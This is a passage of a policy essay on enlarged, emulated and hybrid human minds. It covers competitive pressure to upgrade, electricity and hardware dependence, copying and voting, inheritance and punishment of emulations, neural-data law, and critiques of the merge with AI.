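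### Upgrading because others have

Suppose two lawyers compete for $100,000 of work a year and normally split it equally. An upgrade costs $20,000 a year, and a lawyer who has one wins all the work from a rival who doesn't. The table shows what the first lawyer would earn.

| | Rival stays the same | Rival upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| First lawyer stays the same | $50,000 | $0 |
| First lawyer upgrades | $80,000 | $30,000 |

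Each lawyer earns more by upgrading, whatever the other does, so both upgrade. Each then earns $30,000 instead of the $50,000 they would have earned if neither had upgraded, and neither gains an advantage over the other. Both might have voted for a ban on upgrading. Athletes who would prefer a sport without drugs face the same problem.

The trap depends on the upgrade being useful only for beating a rival. If it let the two lawyers find and complete $160,000 of work between them, each would earn $60,000 after paying for it, and the pressure to upgrade would push them towards something they wanted anyway. Enhancement would probably have both kinds of benefit, since it could help people find cures for diseases, which would help everyone, and also help them compete for the top place in a profession, which only one person can hold at a time.

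Some advocates think the pressure to compete would be permanent. In *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, Millidge argues that people would still want to augment themselves even if they had aligned every AI system, which would bring the competition back. Ordinary humans would then compete with "our own posthuman descendents" instead of AIs, and he thinks that would make very little difference in the long run. Preventing this competition would mean stopping evolution from shaping future populations, for example by controlling which minds may reproduce. He sees two ways to get that much control over society. Either a single AI with the right values becomes dominant, or augmented people act together to prevent large populations of independent AI agents from forming.

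Advocates add to the pressure by warning about it. Pugnet writes that people have a brief window to set the terms of their integration with AI before they are "permanently out of the loop". Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, finds the same call in the work of Robert Ettinger, who promoted freezing the dead for later revival. In 1989 Ettinger described a break in history between "mortality and humanity" and immortality and "transhumanity". People who believe they must act soon have less time to consider whether they want to change.

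But pure AI would probably outcompete upgraded people, contrary to what the lawyers' trap assumes. A law firm that wanted more output would then buy AI instead of upgrading its staff. The pressure to upgrade would be strongest where rules or customs require a human, such as in elected office, on juries and in company boardrooms. Governments could weaken that pressure by deciding what counts as human in these roles, much as chess organisers ban players from consulting a computer. Military commanders might be harder to restrain, because each side would worry that the other was upgrading in secret.

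A guaranteed income would also help, since people would have less reason to upgrade if they could still support themselves after being outcompeted. A ban on very large minds would be easier to enforce than a ban on small ones. Epoch AI finds big datacentres by looking for their cooling equipment in satellite images. But a site running a person would look the same from above as one running chatbots, so inspectors would have to go inside to tell them apart.

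### People who stay as they are

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, refuse many modern technologies and are thriving. There are about 400,000 of them, and their numbers double roughly every 20 years. They live in one of the most technologically advanced countries in the world, and its government exempts many of them from its pension system. But they own their farms, rely on courts and police that their neighbours also help pay for, and don't have to outbid those neighbours for anything scarce.

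People without upgrades might have to compete with datacentre-scale minds for electricity. Households already compete with datacentres for it, and this may be raising prices. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern United States were 76% higher than a year earlier. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports an independent monitor's finding that datacentre construction contributed up to a quarter of the rise. Some observers blame faulty demand forecasts instead, and between 2020 and 2025 the states with the most datacentres often had smaller price rises than the country as a whole. If demand keeps growing at its current pace, American AI datacentres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. All of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025.

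This competition doesn't depend on whether the datacentres contain people. A datacentre-scale mind that was once human might be more sympathetic to people who need heating, because it once needed a warm house itself and might still have relatives who do. But a government would find it harder to stop such a mind from using too much power, because switching off a citizen would be much more serious than switching off a chatbot.

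Enlarged people might also never die. A fortune that earns 5% a year grows 131-fold in a century, and an owner who never died would never owe estate tax. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)* raises the political version of this problem. Rulers and ideologies eventually give way partly because people grow old, so a society of minds that don't age could keep the same leaders and beliefs for a very long time. A legislature could tax wealth yearly instead of at death and limit how long anyone may hold office, but it would have to pass these laws before unaging billionaires could block them.

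### Living on other people's machines

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable AI, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A datacentre-scale mind would probably rent its hardware, as they do.

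A company that rented hardware to an emulated person might itself be renting it. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how technology companies increasingly lease datacentres from separate companies set up to own them, which borrow heavily against the buildings and, more and more often, the chips. If such an owner defaulted, its lenders could claim the equipment running the person's mind, even though the debt wasn't theirs.

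A more ordinary danger is falling behind on the rent. At $8.5 billion a year, a gigawatt costs about $23 million a day. If someone couldn't pay, the provider could run them more slowly, pause them, or delete them and rent the space to somebody else. Pausing is cheap because it needs only storage. The data for one detailed emulation would fill 3 to 5 petabytes, so at an assumed $25 a terabyte, the disks would cost at most $125,000. Even the whole memory of a gigawatt site would fit on about $3.3 million worth of disks. A law against deleting customers who couldn't pay would therefore cost providers very little, while a right to keep running would cost them a great deal.

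A hybrid could not use this safeguard, because the living brain would carry on without the hardware. Disconnection would be something like a massive stroke for someone who had kept most of their memories and skills in a datacentre for ten years.

On a small scale, companies have already abandoned people who depended on their devices. The American firm Second Sight sold a retinal implant called the Argus II, which sent pictures from a camera in the user's glasses to 60 electrodes at the back of the eye. More than 350 people received the company's implants. Strickland and Harris (2022) report in *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported*, an investigation for IEEE Spectrum, that Second Sight stopped making them in 2019 and nearly went out of business in 2020. When Jeroen Perk's external processor broke that November, the company couldn't repair it, and he had to find a replacement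 by asking around. Another user's doctors wanted an MRI scan to check for a brain tumour, but couldn't get the company's help to do it safely with the implant in place.

Second Sight had run short of money, like the company whose failure left Rita Leggett without her seizure detector, and nobody there meant any harm. Users would be safer if makers had to deposit their designs and software with an independent body that could release them after a bankruptcy. Makers could also pay into a fund for long-term support. Emulated people would need the right to move to a rival datacentre, which would have to be able to run the same kind of mind. The move would take 17 to 28 hours over a fast connection of 400 billion bits per second.

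A thief could copy someone just as quickly. The victim might not notice, and the thief could wake the copy and question it for passwords, or threaten to hurt it. One defence is to limit the speed of the site's outgoing connection. At a billion bits per second, copying 3 to 5 petabytes would take 9 to 15 months, though the emulated person could still talk to anyone they liked. The limit wouldn't stop an intruder from changing the person, because editing a few important neural connections could require very little data.

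The people who run the machines would have the same powers without breaking in. Cold Takes describes a controller who programs a whole community of digital people to return to an earlier state whenever a different party wins power or a different religion becomes dominant. The inhabitants would not remember the change, so they would have nothing to protest. Outsiders could detect the reset if they kept their own records of what the community said and did. A datacentre-scale mind should probably not run on hardware controlled by any one organisation, even one made up of the mind's own staff.

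### One person, many votes

Copying would break elections first. Suppose a state gives every copy of an emulated person a vote, and an election is decided by 30,000 votes, roughly the margin in Wisconsin in the 2024 presidential election. One emulated voter with a one-gigawatt datacentre could run 26 to 44 copies at a time, each living for an hour, filling in a postal ballot and then stopping. Casting 30,000 votes this way would take four to seven weeks and cost $48 million to $81 million in electricity.

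Making all of a person's copies share a single vote would stop people from gaining votes by copying themselves, but it would be unfair to copies who had grown apart. After 20 years, two of them might have different jobs and support different parties, and neither would have a full vote. A reasonable compromise would be to give each copy its own vote after 18 years, as with children. The law would have to specify calendar years, because a copy running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 18 years in less than a week. Even then, a billionaire could make copies 18 years before an election, so governments would probably need to limit copying itself. Humans can have both the freedom to reproduce and one vote each because children are slow and expensive to raise.

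An enlarged mind that never copied itself would still have only one vote. Its extra influence would come from money and persuasion, which democracies already find difficult to limit.

Whether an emulation could keep its property would depend first on whether the law recognised it as the person who was scanned. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) reports that Altman has signed up with Nectome, a start-up that hopes to preserve brains for uploading. Under current law, someone who goes through with this is dead, and their heirs inherit everything. If their emulation is later switched on, it will own nothing and owe $14 million to $24 million a year for electricity. Some people who have arranged to be frozen after death have tried to avoid a similar problem by leaving money in trust for themselves in case they are revived.

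A legislature could let the emulation inherit, but it would then have to divide the estate among any copies. The simplest rule would be an equal split unless the person had signed a different agreement before copying. If copies received nothing, a rich person could create a thousand penniless workers who immediately had to earn money for their electricity. The law might reasonably require anyone who makes a copy to provide for it, as parents must provide for a child.

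Criminal law would have to be more precise about what punishment is for. If an emulated accountant steals from a client on Monday and copies herself on Tuesday, both versions will remember committing the theft. A copy restored from Sunday's backup would not remember it, and might be horrified. It seems fair to hold both Tuesday versions responsible but not the Sunday one, but that would give criminals a reason to restore themselves from old backups and delete the guilty version.

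A ten-year prison sentence would be just as ambiguous. At 1,000 times human speed, the accountant could experience all ten years in under four calendar days. At a thousandth of human speed, she would be confined for a decade but feel only about four days pass. A court that mainly wanted to protect the public would choose the slow version, while one that wanted her to reform would need to give her time to think.

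Under current law, a paused person would be neither dead nor alive. Many countries presume that people are dead after they have been missing for about seven years, so someone who paused for ten might wake up to find their spouse remarried and their house sold. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2022) suggests storing the most advanced AI systems so that people could later revive them and improve their lives. An emulated human would have at least as strong a claim to storage. A right to be switched back on is harder to fund than storage, but a society could guarantee a minimum amount of running time. One hour of thought a month would cost $1,600 to $2,700 in electricity and give the person time to read the news and ask whether anyone would pay for more.

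### When one mind has a larger claim than others

Equal rights might not settle what share of resources each mind should get. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2021) consider super-beneficiaries, which would gain far more well-being than humans from the same resources. A digital mind might qualify because it ran very fast, and so lived through more than a year of experience in each calendar year, or because it could feel far more intense pleasure than any human. They also consider minds whose interests might count for more than a human's, as many people think a human's count for more than a mouse's. The philosopher Robert Nozick had used a creature like a super-beneficiary, the utility monster, to object to maximising total happiness, since that goal would require giving everything to the creature if it always benefited most.

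On present hardware, speed alone would not make anyone a super-beneficiary. A gigawatt site that costs $8.5 billion a year could run 26 to 44 people emulated in detail, so each year of digital life at normal speed would cost $190 million to $330 million. The average person lives on a tiny fraction of that. But if the price of computing halved every two years, it would fall a millionfold in about 40 years, and a year of digital life would cost $190 to $330. At that price, someone who only wanted as much happy life as possible would start to favour emulated people over biological ones.

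Shulman and Bostrom don't conclude that humans should give everything up. They point out that for someone maximising total happiness, a world in which super-beneficiaries had 99.99% of resources and humans had 0.01% would be almost as good as one in which humans had nothing. It might also be nearly as good for humans as having everything, because Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to make the world enormously richer. With 0.01% of the total, humans would need the economy to be 10,000 times its present size just to keep what they have now. That would take about 310 years at 3% growth a year, but just over 13 years if the economy doubled every year.

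Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would also need somebody to enforce it, since minds that controlled 99.99% of the world's resources could presumably take the rest. They therefore advise people to plan in advance which kinds of digital mind to create. This is easier for new minds than for enlarged people, who already have rights before they begin to grow. If a mind asked for more hardware because its experiences had become richer, nobody else could observe those experiences. A society could protect everyone equally against harm without accepting that people who grow larger are entitled to more resources.

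### What neurotechnology law covers

The laws in force in 2026 are mostly about privacy. Colorado passed the first American state law on neural data in 2024, and California followed months later. Connecticut and Montana passed theirs in 2025 and Vermont in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. Most of these states added brain data to the sensitive information that their consumer privacy laws already protected.

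In Connecticut, for example, a company generally may not process neural data unless it reasonably needs to or the customer expressly agrees. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) describes Montana's law as the most extensive of the first four, with detailed consent rules for collection, marketing and research. State attorneys general would enforce most of the bills proposed in 2026. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) notes that a few, including two in Illinois, would also let individuals sue.

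The United States has no comprehensive federal law on neural data. Its medical privacy law covers brain recordings made by doctors but not most recordings from consumer headsets, as Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* explains. Chile went further than any American state when it amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. In 2023, Chile's supreme court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's data.

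UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first global standard for neurotechnology in November 2025. The standard covers the technology from design to disposal, but Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes that it isn't legally binding. UNESCO asks governments to protect mental privacy, provide fair access to therapies and prevent misuse at work. It also warns about products that foster dependency, according to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*. That warning is relevant to hybrids, who would depend on their hardware by design.

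These rules would protect a hybrid's living brain much better than the rest of its mind. Montana's law, for instance, covers information obtained by measuring a person's nervous system. Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* asks how lawmakers can clearly define neural data when the term could include almost anything that reveals mental activity. Hybrids would make this much harder. If 99.99996% of someone's computing happened in a datacentre, a company could argue that only data from the remainder counted as neural data. An emulation has no nervous system, so the law might protect its thoughts no more than it protects files on a rented server.

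The state privacy laws also don't require anyone to keep an implant working, and they don't establish who owns a copy of a mind. For now, the most useful change would be to guarantee support for people who already have implants, since they could lose it this year.

### The case against the whole project

Torres asks who will own the computers that digital minds run on and who will get to join those minds. Torres answers that the "tech oligarchs" will keep everyone else out, writing that "the digital afterlife is not for the 99.9 percent." The essay cites the writer Douglas Rushkoff's view that billionaires want to upload themselves to escape the world they are destroying.

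This is partly a guess about motives, and some billionaires might want others to join them. But however generous the owners were, the first places would go to very few people, because electricity would be limited. The remaining 0.1% would be 8.3 million people, and emulating them all in detail would take more than 50 times the world's electricity supply.

Torres also argues that merging would not save humanity even if everyone could do it. Uploaded minds would have no bodies, never age and share memories at will, until the boundaries between them dissolved. Torres would call them a new species, "digital posthumans". On this view, Altman's two futures, in which humans either fade away or merge, are much more alike than they look, because something else replaces humanity in both. The essay makes sharing memories sound easier than it is, since nobody knows how to share even one between brains,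 and uploaded people could presumably refuse. But people who propose merging as a way to save humanity do need to explain why the resulting minds would still be human.

Farman also questions whose idea of humanity the plan would preserve. European thinkers once described a universal human being while excluding women and colonised peoples from political life, claiming they were less rational. Farman thinks transhumanists have a similarly narrow vision, in which intelligence means computation and progress means more of it. A grandmother's skill at looking after children would count for little by that measure, as would most of what people value in each other.

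Critics can also object that upgrading brains puts the burden of adapting on the public rather than on AI companies. People don't usually respond to a polluted river by altering their bodies so that they can drink from it. Altman runs a company that builds AI and co-founded another that hopes to connect people to it, so he could profit from both. If AI threatens people's standing, governments could restrain the companies that make it instead, which would protect everyone, not only those who could afford $41 billion.

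People who favour enlargement reply that safety is not their only reason for wanting it. Millidge writes that much of the universe is "barred from us by our intrinsic hardware constraints". Someone who longs to understand physics that no human brain can hold might want a bigger mind even in a world without competition. Sandberg has defended a right he calls morphological freedom, which lets people change their own bodies or refuse changes. On this view, even if Torres is correct that an enlarged person would belong to a new species, nobody else has the authority to forbid the enlargement. We already accept that people may change themselves profoundly by emigrating or joining a religious order.

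Some people who hold this view don't want to leave access to the market. Farman describes a split between the libertarians who dominate Silicon Valley and a more democratic group associated with the sociologist James Hughes, who wants regulation and social progress alongside enhancement. For that group, Torres's point about the 99.9% is a reason to share the technology, but they couldn't share it until a mind needed far less than a gigawatt.

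The argument from freedom is strongest for changes that mostly affect the person who makes them. It would protect someone who wanted an implant, or an emulation that ran at ordinary speed. A gigawatt mind would use about a fiftieth of the world's AI capacity, and its decisions could affect millions of people who never agreed to its existence. Governments already treat companies of that size differently from private citizens, with audits, competition law and the power to break them up. Breaking up a person would be very hard to justify, which is a good reason to set limits before anyone grows that large.
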